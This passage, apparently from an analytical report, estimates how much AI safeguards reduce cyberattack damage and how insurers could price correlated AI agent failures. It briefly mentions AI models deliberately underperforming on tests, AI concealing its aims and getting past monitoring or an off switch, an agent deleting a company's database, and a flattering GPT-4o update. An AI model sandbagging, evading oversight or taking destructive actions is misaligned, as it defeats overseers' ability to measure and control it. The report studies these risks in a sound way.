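If one AI model refuses a criminal's request, the criminal can try another. Suppose half the attackers in the example switch to an equally capable model without safeguards. Their attempts succeed 11.25% of the time, while the other attackers' succeed 7.5% of the time, so expected damage is $93.75 million. The safeguard now removes $18.75 million, or three eighths of the added damage. In general, if the safeguard removes a share r of the added damage from attackers who stay, and a share f of attackers switch to an equally capable unprotected model, it removes r × (1 − f) of the total added damage.

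The safeguard's effect also depends on how good the alternative is. If the best unprotected model raises success at the critical step to only 80%, the attackers who switch to it cause damage at a rate of $100 million a year rather than $112.5 million. If half of the attackers switch, the safeguard then removes half of the added damage. A developer's safeguards therefore reduce damage most while its model is well ahead of those that anyone can download, and their effect shrinks as those models catch up.

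How many attackers would switch to another model is unknown. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the spread of these abilities may be inevitable. Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected organizations, but CSIS's *Who Pays?* notes reports of unauthorized use and points out that publicly available and Chinese models can also pose a threat. Some criminals will stay with a protected model out of habit or because they lack the skill to run another one, but they probably do less damage than those who switch.

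### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the meaning of a lower test score

The Chinese developer Moonshot has tried a safeguard that remains in place when people download the AI model. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported that this lowered the score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

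This result can look large or small depending on the comparison, and none of the comparisons measures a change in damage. The filter lowered the score by about a tenth and doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The filtered version scored 48 points higher than the previous model, instead of 57.5, so the filter removed about one sixth of the improvement.

Estimating damage from the score requires establishing how the test relates to the steps of a real attack. Suppose the previous model's 33% corresponds to a 50% chance of success at the critical step of the invented attack, and 90.5% corresponds to a 90% chance. If the relationship is linear, the filtered model's score of 81% corresponds to an 83% chance. Expected damage then falls from $112.5 million to about $104 million, so the filter removes one sixth of the damage AI added. But the relationship may not be linear. If the attack depends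 on the hardest tasks and the filtered model fails those, the filter could remove nearly all of the added damage. If the filtered model lost points on techniques that criminals rarely use, the filter removes almost none of it.

An uplift study could help settle this. In such a study, researchers give people the same task with and without AI and compare how many succeed. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) set out to do this for cyberattacks in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. For Kimi, one group would use the filtered version, a second the unfiltered version and a third the previous model. Moonshot would have to provide the unfiltered version under supervision.

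The estimate also requires knowing how many attackers use Kimi and what they would use otherwise. The filter's effect may be reversible. Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Clever wording can get past a refusal but cannot supply knowledge the model never learned. However, someone with the weights can train the model further on the missing material. A fair test would therefore have a skilled team spend a few weeks trying to restore the score, then measure it again.

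Finally, the calculation needs a baseline for damage. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, compares 27 estimates and arrives at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure covers money lost by people and companies, the cost of responding to attacks, and spending on defence.

If AI adds 20% to that total, or $100 billion, and one attacker in ten uses Kimi, a filter that undoes one sixth of the increase for those attackers would save about $1.7 billion a year. That would be a very good return on editing a training set, but it is about 0.3% of all cybercrime damage. GovAI concludes that the data are too incomplete to detect even AI's gradual contribution directly, so nobody could confirm the saving from damage statistics.

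### AI-enabled worms

SaferAI's models mostly add up many moderate losses. GovAI has studied two rare and much larger ones. The first comes from worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. In 2017 the worms WannaCry and NotPetya damaged data around the world. Both used attack tools developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked that April by a group called the Shadow Brokers.

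WannaCry and NotPetya could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine it to Ukraine. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that worst-case versions of either could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

The main obstacle to building such a worm is developing what GovAI calls an elite exploit, a way of breaking into widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI that made such exploits much easier to develop became widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected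 damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

GovAI stresses how uncertain these figures are, but treats them as a reason for developers to test for this ability and consider safeguards if they find it. The survey supports taking the danger seriously, but it gives little help in choosing a measure because respondents disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most.

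When attackers' main obstacle is developing one kind of exploit, refusing to help with that kind is an attractive safeguard because it would interfere little with other work. But the benefit depends on how many groups are trying, since everyone can use an exploit once it leaks, as happened in 2017. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of developing one this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. A safeguard that cuts each group's chance by three quarters lowers this to 22%, a reduction of about two thirds. The same safeguard helps much less when the exploit is easier to develop. If each group starts with a 50% chance, it lowers the overall chance only from 99.9% to 74%.

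Like the telephone calls in the invoice example, the safeguard makes the loss less likely but does not change its size. Quick software updates, divided networks and backups the worm cannot reach would make the loss smaller, but the AI developer does not control any of these.

### The $100 billion blackout

AI companies often set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. Jackson and colleagues criticize many of these for relying only on test scores or narrow threat scenarios with little evidence behind them. A threshold tied to a very large loss, such as the damage from an attack on the American power grid, might seem more sensible.

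GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is some 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* describes a much smaller attack in July 2026, when Iranian hackers forced one British power plant to shut down for four days.

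Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or start a spreading blackout and then keep power from returning. GovAI found no single technical obstacle in either case. Both attacks are hard because they require coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, so there is no equivalent of the elite exploit to test for or to block with a safeguard.

GovAI concludes that this scenario is a poor trigger for costly measures aimed specifically at it. An AI model that enabled low-skilled attackers to run such a campaign would probably already pose worse dangers in other areas, so the measures would come too late. The most capable states may already be able to run one without AI, and outside active conflict the prospect of retaliation deters them more than lack of skill does, so making the attack easier for them might change the risk very little.

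This argument is about where to set the threshold and doesn't imply that the grid is safe. GovAI suggests that attacks causing $10 billion of damage, which look considerably easier, may provide more useful thresholds. A power company can still use the larger scenario to stress-test its plans for restarting after a week without electricity.

### Asking for the total directly

A simpler method would be to show experts a new AI model, with everything known about its abilities, and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. Experts who have used the model know more about it than they could learn from two test scores. They can also account for reactions that are missed by multiplying fixed factors, such as criminals quickly taking up a profitable attack. And if experts agree on each narrow question but not on the total, combining their narrow answers with the organizers' formula hides that disagreement.

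Murray and colleagues partly accept this objection. They acknowledge that narrow questions miss routes an expert would have allowed for in a broad answer, and that experts may imagine different methods at different steps, so the combined estimate may not describe a coherent attack. They therefore stop dividing a step when further detail would add more error than it removes.

Two experts may give different totals in answer to the broad question simply because they have different attacks in mind. Their answers also don't show where a safeguard acts. Experts could estimate the total twice, with and without the safeguard, but the difference between two vague totals is a poor measure of a change that affects one step. The detailed model therefore seems better for comparing safeguards, though the direct answer may well give a more accurate total. Collecting that answer would take little extra time,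 since the experts already spend up to a month of part-time work on a single scenario. A large gap between the direct total and the model's total would be a warning that the model leaves out something important.

### Missing scenarios and linked factors

SaferAI chose its nine scenarios partly because such attacks had been common. This leaves out new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a worm. Murray and colleagues defend the choice for a 12-month horizon, arguing that new kinds of attack would be a small part of the risk over that period. The 12 months have now passed, and AI has improved a great deal.

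Omissions within a scenario can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose AI also opens a second route past the protected step in the invented attack. This route works 40% of the time, independently of the first, and the safeguard doesn't cover it. Attackers who try both routes pass the step 94% of the time without the safeguard and 76% with it. The safeguard then removes 41% of the added damage, but the estimate would be 75% if the model omitted the second route. Records of real attacks can reveal some of these routes. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts real attacks that used AI into the same MITRE ATT&CK categories that SaferAI uses, so those attacks can be compared with SaferAI's models.

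SaferAI also treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, though easier attacks should attract more people. If attempts in the invented case rise in proportion to the success rate, AI increases them from 1,000 to 1,800 and expected damage reaches $202.5 million. The safeguard reduces these to 1,200 attempts and $90 million, which saves $112.5 million, three times the original estimate.

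Defenders' reactions can reduce the safeguard's value. Suppose companies respond to the rise in attacks by improving their security, which lowers attackers' chance of success at another step from 50% to 40%. Damage without the safeguard is then $90 million instead of $112.5 million. If the safeguard keeps losses low enough that companies don't make these improvements, damage with it stays at $75 million, and it saves only $15 million, before counting what the companies would have spent on security. The safeguard is therefore worth between $15 million and $112.5 million a year, depending on who reacts to it.

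Errors in the tests can affect every factor at once. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, all the estimates that depend on its score will be too low. Adding scenarios does not average this error out, because they all use the same scores.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Combining uncertain guesses can produce a result that looks precise, as in a risk model published in June 2026. The model estimates the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It includes six threats, such as AI that conceals its aims, and each must get past two or three barriers, such as monitoring or an off switch. The median result is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

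That interval is much narrower than the inputs justify. For example, the probability that hidden aims arise ranges from 15% to 30%, and the failure rate of monitoring from 40% to 60%. These ranges come mostly from surveys and essays, and many of the values are inferred from those sources, according to the model's notes.

The published interval is narrow because the simulation draws each input independently. In almost every run, some inputs are high and others low, so their effects largely cancel out. But if experts are too optimistic about one barrier, they are probably too optimistic about the others. When the model's sensitivity analysis moved the probabilities of all six threats together, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%, a range three times as wide as the published interval. Setting every input, including the barriers, to its most favourable value gives about 4%, and using the least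 favourable values gives about 30%.

Running the simulation more times would not widen the interval, because the error comes from assuming independence. Even the wider range would not cover threats that the model omits, or barriers that work worse than any expert imagined. Assuming independence can also exaggerate confidence in a safeguard. If an analyst draws the failure rates of ten controls independently, the estimated benefit will look almost certain, even if all ten rates are guesses by the same few people.

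## Insuring AI agents when many losses can arrive together

An insurer can go bankrupt if it wrongly assumes that its customers' losses are independent. The premiums it collects from many firms cover its payouts as long as only a few of those firms have a large loss in the same year. But AI agents at thousands of companies run on models from a handful of developers, so one fault could affect many of them at once.

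### How the price depends on the tail

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is frequency times severity. For a firm with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, that is $10,000 a year. The insurer then adds its expenses and a charge for capital, the money that investors put at risk so that the insurer can still pay in years when claims exceed premiums. The charge pays investors a return on that money. The worse a bad year could be, the more capital the insurer needs and the higher the charge.

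*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a study led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), proposes such a formula for AI agents. The formula multiplies severity, probability and the amount of AI use, then adjusts for the system's design, the sector and "accumulation risk", the risk that one cause leads to many claims.

Suppose 10,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, buy full insurance. Expected claims are $100 million a year, regardless of how the losses are correlated. If the losses are independent, the number of firms with a loss has a standard deviation of about 10, and the 99th percentile of total claims is about $123 million. If every firm relies on the same model and they all suffer losses when it fails, there is a 99% chance of no claims in a given year and a 1% chance of $10 billion.

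To turn this into a price, assume that premiums and capital together must equal the expected shortfall at 99%, ES, and that investors want a yearly return r of 10% on their capital. Ignoring expenses, the total premium is the expected loss plus r times the capital, which works out to

total premium = (E(L) + r × ES) / (1 + r)

| | Expected total | Value at risk, 99% | Expected shortfall, 99% | Premium per firm |
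|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | $100 million | $123 million | $127 million | $10,200 |
| Ten unrelated models, 1,000 firms each | $100 million | $1 billion | $1.44 billion | $22,200 |
| One shared model | $100 million | $0 | $10 billion | $100,000 |

Few firms would pay $100,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Value at risk fails here as it did for the invoice agent, because an insurer that set its capital by the 99% value at risk would hold no capital to cover the shared failure.

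Real firms face both independent and shared failures. Suppose each firm has a 0.9% chance of failing independently, and there is a 0.1% chance that the shared model fails at every firm at once. The expected total loss is still about $100 million. To pay every claim in full when the model fails, the insurer needs $10 billion and must again charge $100,000 per firm. If it excludes the shared failure, it can charge about $9,200. Insurers have a strong reason to exclude the shared failure, because it accounts for a tenth of the expected loss but about 90% of the price.

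The same mixture separates the mitigations:

| Measure | Expected yearly loss | Loss in a year when a model fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Approval rules that halve each firm's own failures but miss the shared fault | $55 million | $10 billion |
| Firms spread evenly over ten unrelated models | $100 million | $1.1 billion |
| Backups and payment limits that halve every loss | $50 million | $5 billion |
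| Insurance for every firm | $100 million | $10 billion |

Spreading firms over ten models instead of one makes a year with a model failure ten times as likely, but each failure affects a tenth as many firms. This holds only if the models' failures are unrelated. Similarly, two checks inside one firm add little if they miss the same things.

Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply more than 80% of the market, but that most companies building on their models keep a second supplier ready. This helps with an outage, which everyone notices, but helps less with a subtle fault, because a firm that hasn't noticed the fault has no reason to switch. For example, in 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model in a way that made it flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and took about a week to reverse the change.

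### What policies covered in 2026

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, released forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover claims for injury, property damage and harm from advertising. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

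Cyber insurers have mostly continued to cover AI-related losses. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported in August that insurers were generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI. Some add endorsements, which are amendments explicitly stating that the policy covers certain AI losses.

An endorsement may cover much less than the policy's headline figure. In an example from Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), a policy with $5 million of cover pays only $500,000 for an AI claim because a lower sublimit applies. Cyber policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid token, so a policy that requires unauthorised access might not have paid.

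Some insurers also exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. Salangsang cites an executive at the broker Aon who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 connected claims from one AI provider's mistake. For an individual firm, giving up cover for such a rare event can be acceptable in return for a much lower premium, but the firm then needs its own plan for that event.

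Such a clause is difficult to enforce. If an agent gives a customer false information, the fault may lie in the underlying model, which the policy excludes, or in the firm's own instructions and data, which it covers. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators could rerun the same request on the underlying model alone. Without logs, they can't do this, and the clause is practically unenforceable. Logging may therefore determine who pays for a loss, even though it didn't help prevent the loss.

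Many older policies don't mention AI and may cover its losses by accident, which insurers call silent cover. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks after the NotPetya worm of 2017, and the Lloyd's insurance market later required property policies to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found many threats that policies neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude. Their comparison uses insurers' public statements, which may differ from the contracts and from what insurers would pay. They consider dependence on a few models the only new obstacle to insurance, because it breaks the condition that losses be independent.

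### The AIUC study and its critics

Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. That figure deserves some scepticism, since they also say in the same study that insurers don't know how exposed they are.

AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, so it gains if companies want specialist cover. Four of the study's listed authors, including the lead author, work there. The others include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, universities and established insurers, though according to the study, being listed doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

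Its best-known warning is that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew cover and companies stopped adopting AI. It compares this to the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks, when insurers excluded terrorism and some airlines and builders could not operate without cover. The $100 billion figure is a stress scenario with no probability attached, so an insurer can't use it to calculate a premium.

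Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, replied that businesses can't adopt AI until someone has quantified and managed the risk.

The critics can point to AIUC's own data. From 2023 to 2025, its index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period, though the study warns that the data are noisy. In October, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reported on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appeared.

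These records are evidence about ordinary losses, but they provide almost no evidence about a shared failure. If the chance of one were 0.1% a year, three years without one would be 99.7% likely. The two sides could both be right, because losses per task could fall while a possible catastrophe gets larger as more firms depend on the same models.

AIUC's commercial interest matters more for its claim that $200 billion of American output over ten years depends on insurers doing their part. The company started from an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will add up to 5.4%, or about $2 trillion, to American output. It assumed that this gain would be proportional to a score for the country's readiness for AI, currently 0.77, and compared the gain at a score of 0.71 with the gain at 0.79. AIUC chose both scores, and the study gives no evidence that insurance would change the actual score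 by that much.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a report for CSIS, proposes four policy interventions to build a robust market, so that insurance speeds up AI adoption. But a policy that discouraged all exclusions could backfire. In the mixed example, the remaining cover is affordable because the shared failure is excluded.

### Whether insurers reward specific controls

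An insurance discount for a payment limit or an approval rule would give a useful public estimate of what the measure is worth. It would also help the insurer keep careful customers. Suppose half of all firms have a 0.5% chance of a $1 million loss and half have a 1.5% chance. If every firm pays the average expected loss of $10,000, the careful firms pay twice their own expected loss and may leave. If they do, the insurer is left with firms that each cost it an average of $15,000. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, found hints of this problem in a survey in which heavy users of generative AI and firms that had already had serious incidents were the most interested in buying cover.

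Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, proposes basing premiums largely on an agent's autonomy. The insurer would ask what authority the company has delegated, which actions need approval first and which systems the agent can change. Trout and colleagues would also ask about access settings, logs, the ability to undo changes and how often human reviewers overrule the agent. They would give a larger discount for a design such as CaMeL, which separates instructions from data, than for a filter that tries to recognise attacks.

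These are recommendations. The discounts that Trout and colleagues document come from other kinds of insurance:

| Insurance | Discount or price difference | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice cover for anaesthetists | 15–25% | Following practices drawn from past claims |
| Cyber | Up to 25% | Good security, such as multi-factor login and sound backups |
| Nuclear power | Up to about 40% | Findings of engineering inspections |

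The anaesthesia case has the best data. After premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began a project that collected confidential claims, looked for recurring causes and published safer practices. Patient deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Drugs, equipment and training probably also improved over those two decades, so it is uncertain how much of the decline the insurers caused. However, the discounts were at least based on records of what had injured patients.

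The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker than it looks. Trout and colleagues note that the best quarter of large cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average, and take this partly as a sign that mandatory controls and advice to customers work. But they define the best quarter by its low payouts, so it would beat the average even if the differences were all due to luck. A fairer test would select insurers by the strictness of their requirements and then compare their claims. A German survey found that losses among insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, against 250% in the economy as a whole, but firms that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

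For AI agents, certification comes closest to a rule that insurers could apply. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, requires an agent to pass technical tests every quarter. Other standards require much less. For false statements by an AI model, for example, AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards and an outside test, while the international standard ISO 42001 doesn't mention the problem. A discount for "certified" agents would therefore mean little unless the insurer named the standard. Trout and colleagues also offer no loss data comparing certified agents with uncertified ones.

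Such data would take a while to collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a control halves a 1% yearly chance of loss, an insurer would need to follow about 4,700 firms with the control and as many without it for a year. By then, the agents would be running on newer models. Trout and colleagues therefore propose that insurers rely on tests of the current system, using ordinary tasks to estimate how often it fails and simulated attacks to estimate how badly. This is sensible, but the tests have all the limits of attack tests, including that they can miss an attack no one has tried before. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, also considers standard benchmarks inadequate for insurers, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*.

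### Pricing a catastrophe from a written scenario

Insurers already price the risk of hurricanes that have never happened. The broker Guy Carpenter (2026) describes how a catastrophe model simulates many physically plausible events, calculates the damage each would do to the insured properties, applies the policy terms and adds up the losses. Modellers use weather records and physics to judge which storms are plausible, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

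*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes filling the gap with stories. It follows the example of an exercise from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which required insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers after an imaginary attack in Atlanta. In the scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest.

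Under the proposal, an agency would write a similarly detailed account of an AI catastrophe. Experienced underwriters, who assess and price risks for insurers, would then estimate the catastrophe's yearly probability and the loss it would cause. The agency would combine these estimates with the record of real events, publish the result and write the next scenario. Different people should write and price the scenarios, presumably because someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story may come to find it likely.

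Each scenario adds its frequency λ times its average severity ξ to the expected loss. Take a faulty update that makes invoice agents at thousands of firms accept forged bank details. If the underwriters put it at 1 in 200 a year and $2 billion, it adds $10 million a year. An analyst who works only from past events might still think of it with some probability π, and on average would leave out

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

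With π at 20%, that is $8 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that analysts who ignore unprecedented events underestimate both the expected loss and its variability.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If underwriters tend to overrate frightening stories, adding more stories makes the estimate worse, and the error goes uncorrected because no catastrophe occurs to check the estimate against. The paper discusses how exaggerated fears could distort the estimates. The same disaster may also be counted twice under different titles. The Atlanta exercise covered only losses. Probabilities are harder to estimate, and each has to refer to a whole class of similar attacks, because a bomb at that exact corner and minute has practically no chance of occurring.

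Underwriters have estimated the frequency of rare accidents well before. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found the insurers had the right order of magnitude. But one success doesn't show that insurers can estimate such risks reliably, and the nuclear insurers could send engineers to inspect the reactors.

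The method could also help underwriters value a mitigation. Carpenter and colleagues want scenarios to include turning points, where a different action would have prevented the catastrophe. Underwriters could price the scenario with and without that action. If a rule that holds all payments to changed accounts for two days would cut the loss in the invoice scenario from $2 billion to $500 million, its expected benefit is $7.5 million a year. The estimate is still a judgement, but anyone who disagrees can see which number to dispute.

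### Moral hazard and the harm that remains

Insurance can weaken the reason to prevent a loss, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose a firm has the usual 1% chance of losing $1 million, and a control that costs $3,000 a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the control saves an expected $5,000, so it is worth buying. If insurance covers the whole loss at a fixed premium, the control saves the firm nothing.

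The insurer can restore the incentive with a deductible, the part of each loss that the firm pays itself. But the deductible would have to be at least $600,000 to make this control worthwhile for the firm, which defeats much of the purpose of the cover. A $4,000 discount works better. It leaves the firm $1,000 better off, and the insurer also gains $1,000 because it saves $5,000 in expected claims.

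But the discount works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm uses the control. An audit isn't enough, because the firm can widen an agent's permissions the next day. Approval logs show that someone clicked, but not whether they considered the request carefully, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. Trout and colleagues want AI developers to share data with insurers on which tools an agent uses and whether its requests for human approval appear as designed. Insurers could then detect a disabled check, but they still couldn't tell whether the reviewer was paying attention.

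Insurance can affect other people's behaviour too. Criminals may prefer victims whose insurers will pay a ransom. Insurers have sometimes helped clients keep damaging findings about an accident out of court, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge, and other firms then can't learn from it.

Even when everyone behaves well, a claim payment moves the loss from the firm to the insurer and its investors. The payment is valuable to a company that couldn't survive a $1 million loss, but it doesn't restore a customer's deleted records or undo an injury, and the total cost to society is at least as high as before. Insurance reduces harm only through the measures that come with it, such as a required backup, a discount for a tested control or a response team that stops a faulty agent sooner.

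None of these helps fix the shared fault if insurers offer them only to the 10,000 firms, because only the developer can repair the model. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that the leading AI developers insure one another through a jointly owned company, as nuclear operators do, so that each would have a financial reason to check the others' safety. American nuclear plants have about $500 million of ordinary insurance, then about $13 billion from the industry as a whole, with the government as a backstop. The limit of each layer would matter a great deal for AI, because developers have less reason to prevent losses that fall to the government.

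## Choosing mitigations by cost, expected loss and tail loss

Few insurers yet offer discounts for particular controls on AI agents, so a company usually has to work out for itself what each control is worth. Money spent on reviewers cannot be spent on backups, and a safeguard can cost more than the losses it prevents. The choice also depends on how much the company fears a very large loss.

### Dividing a fixed budget

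Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive a rule for dividing a budget between making failures rarer and stopping failures before they cause harm. Effort x on the first lowers the failure probability to f(x), and effort y on the second lowers the chance that a failure causes harm to g(y). Each further unit of effort helps less than the one before. If the units cost c₁ and c₂ and the average harm is S, the company wants to minimise

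f(x) × g(y) × S, subject to c₁x + c₂y = the budget

The standard method, due to Lagrange, adds the budget condition to the loss with a multiplier λ and sets the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero. This gives

g(y) × S × |f′(x)| / c₁ = f(x) × S × |g′(y)| / c₂ = λ

The first expression is the loss avoided by spending one more dollar on preventing failures, and the second is the loss avoided by spending it on stopping them. If they differ, the company can reduce its losses without spending more by moving a dollar to the use that avoids more loss.

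The invoice agent's routine errors cost $100,000 a year. Cutting its failure rate from 1% to 0.9% would save $10,000, and so would cutting the clerk's miss rate from 20% to 18%. If the first improvement costs $4,000 and the second $8,000, the next dollar should go to the first. As the easy fixes run out, further cuts to the failure rate will cost more, until both improvements are equally good value.

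Srivastava and Sah's formula doesn't support their conclusion that highly automated systems should shift spending towards oversight. They argue that when failures are more likely to cause harm, lowering that likelihood, g(y), becomes more valuable. But a high g(y) raises the value of preventing failures, since more of them would do damage. Their conclusion requires the further assumption that a high g(y) is also cheaper to lower, which is plausible for a system with no controls but needs evidence.

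Dividing the budget so that returns are equal can also give the worst result. Suppose that spending $50,000 on either task cuts that task's probability to a quarter, and spending $100,000 cuts it to zero. Returns diminish, as the rule requires. Splitting $100,000 evenly makes the two returns equal and leaves a sixteenth of the loss, but spending it all on one task leaves none. A company should therefore compare the even split with spending everything on one task before relying on the rule.

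The paper also works through an invented lender whose AI handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The AI fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of failures cause harm, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. Human review costing $100,000 a month lowers that share to 15% and the expected loss to $225,000, a net gain of $950,000. This assumes excellent reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the lender's reviewers stopped only that share of the harm, the net gain would be about $73,000 a month. Review pays for itself in this example if it stops at least 8% of the harm.

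### The Knight Capital loss

Srivastava and Sah illustrate their framework with Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose software lost about $440 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. They put the maximum exposure at $500 million and the level of automation at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then use 0.9 as the probability that a failure causes harm and write

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

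Solving this gives a failure probability of about 98% for each software release.

The mistake is to treat the loss that occurred as the expected loss. An expected loss is an average over all releases, including those that go well, whereas $440 million is the loss from one release that failed. By the same reasoning, a fire that did $440,000 of damage to a $500,000 house would show that the house had an 88% chance of burning. The method can also produce probabilities above 100%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million, which would make the failure probability 102%.

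A single failure is compatible with almost any failure rate. If a release picked at random had failed, the 95% lower bound on the rate would be only 5%. Even that bound doesn't apply here, because Srivastava and Sah chose this release for its spectacular failure. Estimating the rate also requires counting the releases that went well. If Knight had made 200 similar releases and one had failed this way, the estimate would be 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 2.8%.

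The error also affects the estimated value of controls. Srivastava and Sah suppose that a kill switch and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the chance of harm after a failure from 90% to 15%. At a failure probability of 98%, that saves about $370 million per release. At 0.5% it saves $1.9 million, and at 0.05% about $190,000. They mention oversight costs of $1 million to $5 million a year. For a firm with ten releases a year, the controls would clearly save more than they cost at 0.5%, but might not at 0.05%.

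The order is better evidence of how the loss became so large. A technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still had a disused program that no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

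Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders, so the firm built up positions worth billions. A second technician would have made the failure less likely. An automatic limit would have reduced the loss from the failure, and a company can see the value of such a limit without knowing P(F).

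### The cost of the three invoice measures

Suppose the duplicate check (A) costs the invoice company $20,000 a year, the telephone calls (B) $45,000 and the payment limit (C) $60,000. Each saves an expected $50,000, so the costs decide which is best on average:

| | Yearly cost | Net expected saving | Expected shortfall at 99% below $6 million? | Every loss below $6 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
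| A: duplicate check | $20,000 | $30,000 | No | No |
| B: telephone calls | $45,000 | $5,000 | Yes | No |
| C: payment limit | $60,000 | −$10,000 | Yes | Yes |

A company that cares only about average loss would buy A first, then B, and leave out C. If a company's board limits expected shortfall at 99% to $6 million, either B or C is enough to meet the limit. But if any loss above $6 million would close the company, only C helps.

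The savings from B and C don't add up, because both act on the same loss. Once the limit has capped the theft at $5 million, halving its 1% chance saves only $25,000 a year, so B then costs $20,000 more than it saves. The duplicate check acts on other losses and saves $50,000 in any combination:

| Measures | Cost plus expected loss | Expected shortfall, 99% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $10.1 million | $10.1 million |
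| A and B | $165,000 | $5.05 million | $10.05 million |
| A and C | $180,000 | $5.05 million | $5.05 million |
| B and C | $230,000 | $2.6 million | $5.1 million |
| All three | $200,000 | $2.55 million | $5.05 million |

C costs $10,000 more than its expected saving, and this difference is the price of tail protection. For that price, the company halves its largest possible loss, provided the limit holds. If the company would otherwise have bought B, the price is $15,000, because it also gives up B's net saving of $5,000. That is still a small sum for a company that a $10 million theft would bankrupt.

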